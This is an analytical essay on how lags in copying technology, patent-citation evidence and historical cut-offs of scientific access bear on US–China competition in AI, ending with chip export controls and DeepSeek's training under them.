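How much a follower loses depends on how long it has to wait. Paul Krugman based a theory of trade on this delay in *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (1979). He divided the world into a North that invents new goods and a South that only imitates. Each year the North invents new goods equal to a fraction i of all existing goods, and at first only the North can make them. Each year the South learns to make a fraction t of the goods it can't yet make, so the average lag is 1/t years.

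Let n be the number of all goods and N the number that only the North can make. Each year N gains the new goods, i × n, and loses those the South has learned to make, t × N. N's share of all goods eventually settles at a constant level. At that point N must be growing at the same rate as n, which is i:

i × n − t × N = i × N, so N/n = i/(i + t)

Suppose i is 0.2 a year. With an average lag of one year, t is 1 and the North alone makes 0.2/1.2, or 17%, of all goods. With a lag of four years, t is 0.25 and the share is 0.2/0.45, or 44%.

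The lag affects wages because the North's workers can concentrate on goods that nobody else makes. Krugman assumed that one worker makes one unit of any good that people in the region know how to make, so a good's price equals the local wage. Suppose there are 100 goods, 1,000 workers in the North and 5,000 in the South, and people buy a quarter as much of a good if its price doubles relative to the others.

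| Average lag | Goods only the North makes | Northern workers per good | Southern workers per good | Northern wage relative to Southern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 16.7 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Four years | 44.4 | 22.5 | 90 | 2 |

With the four-year lag, the world has four times as much of each Southern good as of each Northern one, so Northern goods sell for twice as much and Northern workers earn twice as much. With the one-year lag, the North has a sixth of the workers and makes a sixth of the kinds of goods, so its wage advantage disappears. A shorter lag would also leave wages equal, since some Northern workers would switch to making older goods.

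In Krugman's model, the North has to keep inventing to keep its higher wages, because the South eventually learns to make every existing good. The number of goods the South can make grows by 20% a year in the long run, the same rate as the North's, so a longer lag in learning to make new goods makes the South poorer without slowing its long-run growth. But the South can't influence that rate, and if the North invents more slowly, growth slows in both regions.

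### How well the model fits AI

Krugman's model describes one feature of AI well. Methods such as the Transformer are invented in a few places, but competent engineers almost anywhere can later use them, so countries have to keep inventing new ones to stay ahead.

The model also shows that a lag of even a few months can matter when a field moves quickly, because the North's share of goods depends only on the rate of innovation multiplied by the average lag. If new methods appeared at a rate of 1 a year instead of 0.2, a one-year lag would give the North 50% of all goods, the same share as a five-year lag at the slower rate. With a lag of 130 days, the time between o1-preview and R1, the share would be about 7% at the slower rate and 26% at the faster one. Nobody has measured the rate of innovation for AI methods, so these figures are only illustrations.

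Krugman's assumption that the South never invents anything doesn't fit AI, because American companies have adopted several Chinese methods. In his model, imitation is also free and happens at a fixed rate, whereas Cohen and Levinthal would expect the rate to depend on the South's own research. A government that cut research because foreign methods were freely available might therefore lengthen the lag before its country could use them.

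In the economic model, new goods are no better than old ones and don't help anyone invent more. By contrast, a new AI model often makes its predecessor nearly worthless, and companies now use their best models for research. If a lead in AI speeds up the leader's research, the rate of innovation, i, will rise with the lead, and a follower could fall further behind even if it copies as quickly as before.

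In modern versions of the theory, all countries can innovate, but some are better at it than others. Sampson estimates in *Technology Gaps, Trade, and Income* that differences in this ability explain a quarter to a third of the variation in wages among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that is roughly right, being good at research makes a country noticeably richer even when ideas cross borders fairly freely, though most of the variation in wages has other causes.

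### Ding's argument for diffusion

One such cause may be how widely a country uses new technology. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout the economy, more than by inventing them or dominating a new industry. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, can be used in many industries and keep improving. Ding disagrees with scholars such as George Modelski and William Thompson, who explain the rise of great powers by their lead in the most dynamic industries of the time.

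Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions:

- In the first, France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had many more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair iron machinery.
- In the second, Germany led in chemicals. The United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another.
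- In the third, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips during the 1980s. It didn't overtake the United States, which spread computers more widely and trained more software engineers.

Ding thinks the important institutions are those that train large numbers of ordinary engineers and connect them with researchers. Arora and colleagues' account of American universities fits this view well. In the 1920s the University of Akron trained people for the local rubber industry, and scientists at the University of Oklahoma pioneered the use of seismic waves to find oil. Graduates of these universities could put new methods to use even though the universities didn't lead the world in theory.

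Three cases are too few to rule out other explanations. The United States of 1900 also had a large population, abundant natural resources and a huge internal market. Invention and diffusion are also hard to separate, because Britain invented much of its steam machinery and the United States much of its computing. Japan's failure to overtake the United States is weaker evidence than a rise would be, because its property crash and ageing population could also explain that failure.

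AI may also differ from the earlier technologies because an AI company can use its models to look for better training methods, whereas installing electric motors didn't make a factory better at inventing them. Ding's theory concerns economic strength over several decades, so it is less useful to a country deciding what to do if a supplier withdraws a model or a chip next month. Still, the historical cases make it hard to believe that a country must invent a technology to become rich from it.

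### "From 0 to 1" and "from 1 to 10"

Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, makes a related argument about China in a September 2025 essay, translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*. Huang accepts that China is relatively weak at original breakthroughs, or going "from 0 to 1", but sees its strength in going "from 1 to 10", which means improving a technology, making it cheap and selling it widely.

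Huang wants China to build on that strength. He thinks resilience may matter more than breakthroughs in a long stalemate with the United States, and China has a vast market and nearly every kind of industry. In the Pearl River Delta, around Hong Kong and Guangzhou, he says a company can find everything from raw materials to design and sales within 100 kilometres. He wants the government to buy AI for hospitals, schools, transport and state-owned companies, but to let the market choose the technology. He argues that China should aim for "not losing", by keeping up where it matters most instead of trying to lead everywhere.

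He also warns against spending too much on basic research. Fear of foreign "chokepoints" has led the Chinese government to give it priority, and he says many applied projects have got funding by calling themselves basic, then produced papers that nobody uses. He thinks foreign governments block technologies but can't seal off the science behind them, which is close to Arrow's argument.

Huang and Ding agree that using technology well matters more than inventing it, but they disagree about which of the two China is good at. Ding found in a 2023 article that China did much better on measures of producing new technology than on measures of spreading it. Huang cites high-speed rail, mobile payments and electric cars as evidence that China uses technology well. Both can be right, because a country can be excellent at scaling up a few industries while most of its smaller companies use little new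 technology. Those smaller companies matter a great deal in Ding's theory, so Huang's examples don't establish that China has the strength it would need.

The weakest part of Huang's essay is its explanation of the gap. He follows Wu Guosheng, a philosopher of science at Tsinghua University, in arguing that Chinese culture has valued useful learning far more than knowledge for its own sake. But American universities had the same reputation for practical work until the Second World War. Federal support for university research then grew more than sixfold in real terms between 1955 and 1965, and basic research rose from 52% to 76.5% of the total. Their practical tradition evidently didn't stop these universities from leading the world in most sciences by the mid-1960s, once there was enough money and prestige in theory. A team in Beijing developed residual connections in 2015, which is also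 evidence against the cultural explanation in China.

The distinction between "0 to 1" and "1 to 10" is also less clear in practice. Nelson describes how William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but for reasons they hadn't predicted. Shockley returned to the physics and won a Nobel Prize for the resulting theory. Similarly, DeepSeek was trying to save memory and computing power when it developed methods that other laboratories later used. A country that is good at application will run into problems that call for new theory, and it can develop that theory if it has people who are free to work on those problems.

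### The advantages of going first

Huang's own history of the field contains a good argument for original research. He writes that between 2012 and 2019 the United States gained control of AI's chokepoints "at the origin", as algorithms, chips and data developed together. (He counts AlphaGo as part of this American lead, although DeepMind built it in London.) The algorithms were public, and the chokepoint was Nvidia's hardware, which a government can withhold. But Nvidia's early place in deep learning helped make its chips and software the standard, so a country that relies on published research can still become dependent on the equipment that developed alongside it.

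Those who invent methods also choose the direction of research. Progress with the Transformer came to rely on more and more chips, which suited American companies with large budgets. A country with few advanced chips might have preferred an architecture that needed less computation, but it had to start with the one everybody was already improving.

Another advantage is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and seldom write down. Cohen and Levinthal expected such knowledge to be the hardest for outsiders to absorb. Even the Transformer's own team needed Noam Shazeer's rewritten code to get good results. A paper describes the version that worked, but usually leaves out most of the failed attempts and the small adjustments that improved the results. Experienced researchers can take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, so followers may be able to gain it by hiring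 them. Laboratories that can't hire such people have to learn by making the same mistakes, which takes time and computing power.

Finally, the originator can keep its next method secret. Arrow argued that nobody can use information productively without revealing at least part of it, and OpenAI did reveal something about its method when it announced o1. But a company that uses a new method only inside its own laboratory reveals very little. Competitors may not learn that the method exists until the company has used it to develop several others. This secrecy is the strongest objection to Huang's claim that nobody can seal off basic research. The claim is reasonable for university science, but less so for a field in which companies do much of the leading work and have stopped publishing their best methods.

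### Lags and changes of direction

These arguments imply different lags. If knowledge is close to a public good, competent followers should reproduce new methods within months, and the delay should do them little harm. If tacit knowledge matters more, the lag should be long compared with the time before the next important advance. A follower that needs six months to copy each method has the latest one most of the time if advances come every three years, but is always behind if they come every four months.

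Whether the lag is growing matters even more. Under Krugman's assumptions it stays constant, while lockout or AI-assisted research would lengthen it. The public record shows little sign of growth so far. DeepSeek took about four months to match American companies with R1, and about four months again when it later matched them on mathematical proofs. But these intervals start when a company announces a result. If companies wait longer before announcing, the true lag could double while the public one stays the same. Dated internal records, such as those that come out in lawsuits, would be better evidence than release dates.

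The third thing to observe is whether followers can change direction when the leaders' methods don't suit them. A follower that can only copy will remain dependent, however quickly it copies, because others decide what it works on next. It gains some influence over the field if it develops a method for its own needs and the leaders adopt it. Chinese developers have done this with rotary encoding and training methods such as GRPO. They haven't yet done it with a whole architecture, although nobody in the United States has replaced the Transformer either.

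## What patents reveal about reliance on foreign science

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years, in return for publishing a description of it. The description names the methods and lists earlier patents and, less often, scientific papers. Researchers can use these records to estimate how much a country's inventors draw on foreign work. Two large analyses from 2026 made such estimates for China, and their results seem to conflict. Chinese patents as a whole now draw more on Chinese than on American science, but Chinese AI patents still rely heavily on American technology.

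### Matching patents to papers

Chen and Esposito (2026) compared the wording of Chinese patents with that of scientific papers. They used a dictionary of 27 million phrases, such as "atomic force microscope", that first appeared in papers after 1900. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023) had compiled this dictionary for *Beyond Citations* from the titles and abstracts of 75 million papers. Chen and Esposito linked a patent to every paper that shared one of these phrases with it and had used the phrase at least a year before the patent application. This connected 6.4 million patents to 38 million papers.

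All the papers that share a phrase split one unit of credit, because a common phrase can appear in thousands of papers and would otherwise outweigh rarer phrases. Suppose a Chinese company patents a camera that finds faults in batteries, and the patent contains two phrases from the dictionary.

| Phrase (invented figures) | Earlier papers | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| "convolutional neural network" | 1,000 | 400 | 150 |
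| "electrode defect segmentation" | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Chinese papers receive 0.4 of the credit for the first phrase and 0.2 for the second, a total of 0.6 out of 2, or 30%. American papers receive 0.15 and 0.5, or about 33%. If every paper counted equally, the first phrase would almost entirely determine the result, and the Chinese and American shares would be 40% and 15%.

By this measure, Chinese papers supplied 1% of the science behind Chinese patents in 2000 and 26% in 2025. The American share fell from 32% to 17% over the same period, and China passed the United States in 2021. China's share was also larger than the American share when Chen and Esposito counted only highly cited journals. But the rest of the world supplied the other 57% in 2025, so China is still far from supplying most of the science its inventors use.

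Chen and Esposito also sorted the patents into eleven areas that matter to US technology policy, including AI. In the eleven areas combined, Chinese papers had a larger share than American ones in 2025, though American papers were still ahead in biotechnology. That total mixes AI with fields such as batteries and new materials, so it doesn't show which country leads in the science behind Chinese AI patents. The AI area is also broad, covering vehicle steering, drones and the automatic control of drilling as well as neural networks, speech and computer vision.

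### Old and new ideas

A paper that uses a phrase may not have introduced the idea, so Chen and Esposito also looked for the first paper to use each phrase. They separated newer phrases from those that were at least ten years old when they appeared in a patent.

| Age of the idea when it appeared in a Chinese patent | Began in the United States | Began in China |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 41% | 3% |
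| Less than ten years | 12% | 46% |

The phrases in Chinese patents are typically about 43 years old. China's growing overall share therefore comes mainly from Chinese researchers publishing many papers on ideas that began elsewhere. In the battery example, China gets 40% of the credit for convolutional networks, regardless of who invented them.

This still matters for dependence, because a country whose researchers write hundreds of papers about an idea clearly has the expertise to use it. The old ideas show that China relied on American science in the past, but it is hard to see how the United States could now use that past reliance to hold China back.

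The figures for newer ideas are better evidence of original work, but they probably overstate China's contribution, because inventors tend to pick up new ideas from people near them. Arts and Melluso, in *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, found this in American patents. In the first five years after an idea appeared, 12% of the patents that used it had an inventor who was an author of the original paper, had worked with one, or shared a collaborator with one. Over the whole period, the figure was below 1%. A sample of Chinese patents will therefore contain many new Chinese ideas even if other countries produce just as many. The 46% shows that Chinese inventors have a large domestic supply of new ideas, but not that China produces more of them than the United States.

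### Citations between AI patents

Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, looked at AI alone and used citations instead of phrases. Neither country's patent office has an official AI category, so they trained a language model on American patents that people had labelled as AI or not. In tests, 97.0% of the patents that the model classed as AI were AI patents, and it found 91.3% of all the AI patents. The US patent office's model scored 40.5% and 37.5% on the same two measures.

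Those tests used carefully chosen examples, so the model probably makes more mistakes on ordinary patents. It also uses a broad definition of AI. Fang's team gives the example of a controller that cools a computer chip using fuzzy logic, an older technique for handling imprecise quantities. The model classified about a fifth of all patents granted in China and in the United States in 2023 as AI patents, 183,302 and 48,197 respectively. Such totals, which Stanford HAI's yearly index also includes, show how much AI-related patenting a country does, but very little about where the methods came from.

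To measure reliance, Fang's team compared how readily Chinese patents cite American and Chinese ones:

p = (citations to US patents / number of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents / number of Chinese patents)

Suppose Chinese AI patents cite American patents 2,000 times and Chinese patents 10,000 times, and there are 8 million American and 4 million Chinese patents they could cite. That is 250 citations per million American patents and 2,500 per million Chinese ones, so p, the ratio of the two rates, is 0.1. A value of 1 would mean that inventors had no preference for patents from their own country. Dividing by the number of patents keeps China's rapid growth in patenting from being mistaken for a change in how inventors cite.

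Chinese and American AI patents have cited each other more often since about 2005. Compared with other patents from the same country, Chinese AI patents are more likely to cite American patents, and American AI patents are less likely to cite Chinese ones. The imbalance is greatest in fields based on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware. In a later summary, Fang and colleagues conclude that tighter restrictions on collaboration would hurt China more than the United States.

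Two weaknesses in the measure probably exaggerate China's reliance on the American frontier. It counts citations to every American patent, including old patents and those unrelated to AI. It also counts any patent granted by the Chinese patent office as Chinese, whoever owns it. Microsoft, IBM and Google are among the ten largest holders of Chinese patents on language processing. When Microsoft patents an invention in China and cites its own earlier American patents, the measure counts this as Chinese reliance on the United States. Chen and Esposito avoided most of this problem by including only inventions whose owners applied for a patent in China first.

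### Who holds the patents

The same data show that different kinds of organisation patent AI in each country. IBM and Microsoft lead almost every branch of AI in the American data, and nearly all the other large holders are companies too. In China, the leaders include private companies such as Tencent and Baidu, the state-owned electricity company State Grid, and several universities, among them Zhejiang and Tsinghua.

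Fang and colleagues describe Chinese AI patenting as more dispersed, which is right for the mix of institutions but misleading for geography. The ten Chinese cities that led in the early 2000s still produced about three quarters of new AI patents at the end of the period, while the ten American areas that led in the late 1970s produced about half. Patenting is spreading quickly to new cities in China and has almost stopped spreading in the United States, but it had several more decades to spread there.

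Fang's team also argues that Chinese companies use state-funded research more than critics think. Its evidence is that, after adjusting for the number of patents each group holds, the shares of private companies' citations are 0.467 for other private companies, 0.321 for state-owned companies and 0.212 for universities and institutes. The two state groups together get 0.533, more than the private group. But a company with no preference would give each of the three groups 0.333, so the two state groups would get 0.667. Private companies therefore cite the state sector less than they would without a preference.

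Chinese private companies favor company patents over academic ones more strongly than American companies do. American companies cite a university's patent about 90% as readily as a company's (0.475 against 0.525), while Chinese private companies cite a university's or institute's patent only about 45% as readily as another private company's. The large number of AI patents from Chinese universities is therefore weak evidence that private companies build on them.

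### How both results can be true

Chen and Esposito looked for shared phrases in patents and scientific papers from all fields, up to 2025. Fang's team looked at citations from AI patents to other patents, up to 2023. The results can differ for any of these reasons.

The choice of fields alone could be enough. Suppose China grants 1,000 patents, 200 of them in AI, and each patent contains the same number of scientific phrases.

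| Invented figures | Patents | Share of science from Chinese papers | Share from American papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 200 | 15% | 35% |
| Everything else | 800 | 30% | 12% |
| All patents | 1,000 | 27% | 17% |

American papers supply more than twice as much of the science behind AI as Chinese papers do, but China leads across all fields because most patents are in fields other than AI.

The two methods can also give different results for a single patent. The battery camera patent may share most of its phrases with Chinese papers, while its only foreign citation is to an American company's patent on image recognition. It would look fairly self-reliant by Chen and Esposito's method, but its citation would add to Fang's evidence of reliance on the United States.

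Other research suggests that China's reliance has fallen but not disappeared. In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) used nearly the same citation measure as Fang's team, but for all technologies between 2000 and 2021. They defined dependence as the gap between how readily each country cites the other. China's dependence rose until about 2009 and has declined since, even though the two countries have increasingly cited each other. For example, if China's value of p rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while the American value rises from 0.1 to 0.3, both countries are learning more from each other, but the gap halves.

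Fang's results are harder to reconcile with the figures for individual fields. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling and Dependence*, a summary of an earlier version of Han's work, reports that China's dependence fell more steeply in newer fields, including neural networks. Fang's team found the largest imbalance in much the same area. The gap in AI may have started wider than in other fields and remained wider despite shrinking faster. The two teams also define the fields differently, so neither result rules out the other.

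A country can rely less on foreign ideas because it has better ones of its own, or because its inventors are making smaller changes to what they already have. Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, used a language model to represent the meaning of every Chinese invention patent filed between 1985 and 2019, then estimated which earlier patents had most influenced the direction of later ones. The share of Chinese patents with more influence than American ones rose from about 30% in 2000 to just under 60% in 2010 and then levelled off. Over the same decades, Chinese patenting became narrower and changed direction more slowly.

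### New phrases and new ideas

All of Chen and Esposito's results depend on phrases being a good stand-in for ideas. Arts and colleagues found that papers that led to Nobel Prizes were especially likely to introduce new phrases, which supports using the method to study great discoveries. But a quarter of all papers introduce at least one new phrase, and most of these phrases appear in few later papers, so many of them must be new names for small variations.

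Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators*, tested whether new phrases indicate original work by surveying researchers about 2,226 of their own papers. Researchers were only slightly more likely to call a paper novel if it had more new phrases. An increase of one standard deviation, which is fairly large, would raise an even chance to about 53%. The survey showed no link between new phrases and opening up a new topic. It covered fields such as medicine, physics and engineering but not computer science, where new names for models and datasets appear constantly. The 46% of newer ideas that began in China may therefore include many that are only new names.

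A phrase can also begin in industry. Arts and Melluso found that 43% of the phrases found in both papers and American patents appeared in a patent first. A later inventor who uses such a phrase may have learned the idea from a patent or a product, but Chen and Esposito's method would still attribute it to science.

### What citations leave out

The legal purpose of citations in patents is to mark out what is new about an invention, and they are a poor record of what the inventor learned from. Arts and Melluso cite a survey in which American inventors said that about half of the patents cited in their own patents had not influenced them. Inventors also leave out work they knew. When a patent used an idea from a paper by one of its own inventors, it cited that paper only 36% of the time.

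Patent offices also collect citations differently. American applicants must disclose earlier work they know is relevant, while citations on Chinese patents come mostly from examiners. Examiners in both countries must search foreign and domestic patents, as Han and colleagues point out in an earlier draft, *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance* (2022). But far more Chinese engineers and examiners read English than American ones read Chinese. This could make Chinese patents cite American ones more often than the reverse, even if each country's inventions were equally useful to the other. Because language doesn't easily explain why the imbalance is larger in AI than in other fields, Fang's comparison between fields is more convincing evidence than the overall imbalance.

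### Why patents miss foundational AI methods

The ideas that matter most to AI spread mainly through papers and code. Google patented the Transformer, but engineers elsewhere learned it from the 2017 paper and have little reason to cite the patent. Researchers seldom look to patents for ideas, judging by what they cite. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026) notes that earlier large-scale work found very few citations from papers to patents. Fang's data can therefore show whose patented technology Chinese companies use, but they largely leave out the architectures and training methods that technology relies on.

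Chen and Esposito do use papers, but only those in journals that meet a minimum citation standard. AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences or post it online. The papers on residual connections and the Transformer appeared at conferences, and OpenAI released PPO as a preprint. If an American group introduces a phrase at a conference and a Chinese group is the first to use it in a journal, the method could record the idea as Chinese. The same could happen to a Chinese idea, so the direction of the error is unclear. The error is likely to be larger in AI than in chemistry or medicine.

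The phrase dictionary also stops at 2023, although the papers and patents run into 2025. This matters little in most fields, because most phrases in patents are much older, but for reasoning models the cutoff excludes nearly all the new vocabulary. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, so the analysis can't count GRPO as a new Chinese idea, and can link patents that use it to papers only through older phrases.

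## What happened when access to leading research was cut

Patents and citations show whose work inventors use, but not how well they would manage without it. Sudden breaks in access are better evidence, because the people affected usually didn't choose or expect them. Economists compare a group that relied heavily on what it lost with a similar group that didn't.

Suppose chemists who rely on foreign papers publish ten papers a year before a war and six a year during it, while chemists who rely on work from home go from ten to nine. The second group's decline suggests that the war's other effects reduced output by about one paper a year, so the estimated effect of losing the foreign papers is the remaining three. This estimate is causal only if the two groups would have changed in the same way had access not been cut, which researchers check by comparing earlier trends and ruling out other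 differences between the groups.

### The boycott of German science

The First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany, whose scientists had won more than 40% of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used the date stamps on journals in Harvard's library to measure how long they took to arrive. One German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose only from 10 days to 27. After the war, Allied scientists kept Germans out of many international conferences and ended the boycott only in 1926.

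The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers showed no such fall, so scientists were probably unaware of the newer work rather than unwilling to cite it.

American biochemists had relied on leading research from the Central countries, while American biologists had relied more on research done in the United States. After 1914 the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. Across countries and fields, scientists who lost access also produced less research that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was at least twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

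This is strong causal evidence. The war could have hurt these scientists in other ways, but Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. They also checked obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research weren't more likely to die. But the 30% is a gap between two groups of American scientists, and doesn't show how much the United States lost overall.

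### The dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Some departments lost many people and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of these losses with those of Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted, while losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, from which the department recovered.

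Students suffered more than established professors. *Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) found that in mathematics departments, a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of professors raised a doctoral student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. *Peer Effects in Science* reports that professors did no worse after losing colleagues in their own department, but that the quality of their co-authors mattered a great deal. A country that loses its best researchers may therefore see much of the damage a generation later.

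The United States gained some of the people Germany had dismissed. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, compared chemical fields in which the émigrés held patents with fields in which only other German chemists held them. American patenting rose 31% more in the émigrés' fields. Only 26 of the 93 dismissed chemistry professors they identified went to work in the United States.

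The émigrés might have chosen fields that were already about to grow, so Moser and colleagues made a second estimate based on the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, including those who went elsewhere. This estimate showed a 71% increase. One possible reason for the higher figure is that antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down the biochemist Carl Neuberg. The estimates are smaller when they allow for each field's earlier growth, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

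Most of the increase came from Americans who were new to these fields, and most of them had never patented in any of the 166 fields in the data. The émigrés' own co-inventors became especially active only after 1940. The United States benefited because many people there were ready to learn from the émigrés, and even so the benefits took years to appear.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

Long isolation left Soviet mathematics excellent in some fields and nearly absent from others. In 1936 a political campaign attacked the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin for publishing his best results abroad, and from then on his colleagues published almost entirely in Soviet journals. The authorities also opened their foreign mail. By the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians were publishing 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. They were also nearly absent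 from computing, which needed expensive equipment.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares Americans who worked in the same fields as the Soviets with those who didn't. Complete overlap with Soviet fields reduced an American's output by 0.13 papers a year, or about 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008. The average American mathematician published 6.8 papers in that period, so the loss was about a third. This is causal evidence, because nobody chose a field in the 1970s expecting the Soviet Union to fall.

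The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much. University posts and journal pages were limited, so the newcomers partly displaced the people already there. Industrial chemistry in the 1930s could probably expand more easily, which may be why the German émigrés had the opposite effect. AI is more like chemistry in this respect, since companies can create new jobs and anyone can post a paper online.

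### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to fight economic espionage. Many of its cases were instead about researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese jobs or income. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, had begun investigating scientists with Chinese connections a few months before the initiative started. Both programmes made joint research with China riskier, though neither banned it. The department ended the initiative in early 2022.

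*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues) studied more than 113,000 American life scientists. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered American scientists in many fields, and *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) covered researchers in China. All three compared researchers who had worked with colleagues in the other country to those whose foreign co-authors were elsewhere. ABC17 News reported the size of the fall that Jia's team found.

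| Study | Group affected | Comparison group | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | American life scientists with Chinese co-authors | Those with other foreign co-authors | Citation impact down 10% |
| Li and colleagues | American scientists with Chinese co-authors | Those with other foreign co-authors | Federal research money down 17.5% a year |
| Aghion and colleagues | Chinese researchers with American co-authors | Those with European co-authors | Citations down 6%; papers in top journals down about 9% |

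These studies were designed to find causes and are fairly convincing. They are weaker than the wartime evidence because the pandemic began soon afterwards and may have disrupted links between China and America more than others. None measures the effect on AI separately.

By the end of 2021, 92% of the American scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. Many had moved to new topics, and those who did lost less funding on average. But they had chosen to move, so something other than the new topic may have protected them. Changing topics didn't help scientists of Asian descent, those early in their careers or those in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology.

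Aghion and colleagues estimate that Chinese researchers lost about four times their American partners' share of the work. If one of a paper's four authors is American, that share is a quarter of a paper, so the loss is roughly one whole paper. They calculate that without the restrictions Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000, while the loss across all journals was only 4%. They call the overall effect modest, which is fair for total output but less so for top journals. They also attribute the whole fall in joint papers to American policy, so they probably overstate the damage.

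Other work that Aghion's team cites points to a smaller effect. Li and Wang, using a similar design, found a considerably smaller loss. Flynn and colleagues found that Chinese researchers who cited American work did about as well after 2018 as those who cited British work. Losing American co-authors seems to have hurt, while people who only needed to read American papers could carry on. In the fields most exposed to the NIH investigations, both countries published less than the rest of the world in 2019 and 2020, according to Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*

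### Joint American and Chinese AI papers

The main evidence on AI itself is correlational. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. It matched joint papers with others that had the same year, team size and lead institution. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than their matches throughout the period, while American-led papers with Chinese co-authors did so only in later years.

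The pattern also held among papers by the same lead author. Joint papers were more likely to get into leading conferences, where reviewers don't see the authors' names, so reputation alone doesn't explain their success. But researchers choose their partners and may save their best ideas for the strongest of them. Some of the joint papers would have done well without the foreign co-author.

Chinese-led papers did even better with partners in countries such as India, South Korea and Britain than with American partners, while American-led papers did best with Chinese partners. AlShebli and colleagues therefore suggest that the United States may have more to lose than China if the two countries stopped collaborating. However, joint papers were a small part of either country's output, and the data end before ChatGPT.

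Simple counts of joint research are less informative. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* finds that joint technical research peaked in 2019, though the United States is still China's largest partner. CSET's *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration* removed joint papers from each country's total and found that China's partners lost a larger share than China did. This method assumes that the researchers would have written nothing in place of the joint papers, which is unlikely.

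### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The first rules applied only to chips that were both fast and had fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia could still sell China the H800, a fast chip with slower connections. The government banned H800 sales to China a year after the first rules. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s it had bought before the ban.

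*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes the consequences. The links between H800s in the same machine carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the unrestricted H100. DeepSeek's engineers therefore trained the model without tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each layer across several chips and requires constant traffic between them. They also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, because a token that uses eight experts might otherwise have to be sent to eight machines. The export rules don't explain that second change, because the links between machines were ordinary equipment that American laboratories also used.

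The shortage of advanced chips clearly redirected some of DeepSeek's engineering, but it's harder to show that the shortage led to the main ideas. Sparse networks and lower memory use save money for every developer, and Google scaled up mixture of experts, a type of sparse network, in 2017 without facing chip restrictions. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have invented with better chips, and there is no good comparison group.

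DeepSeek trained its model on American chips, although Daniel Hook, who runs the research-data company Digital Science, called DeepSeek an example of China's "technological independence" in the company's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world, compared with leading closed models, to less training computation.

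Other Chinese developers describe the same limit. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%. Lin said serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, while American companies could devote far more to research. Chinese companies have an interest in blaming the controls for their difficulties, but admitting those difficulties also makes them look weaker.

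Replacing American chips has been difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. In January 2026 the Beijing company Zhipu released an image generator that it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware, so Chinese chips can at least train models of moderate size.

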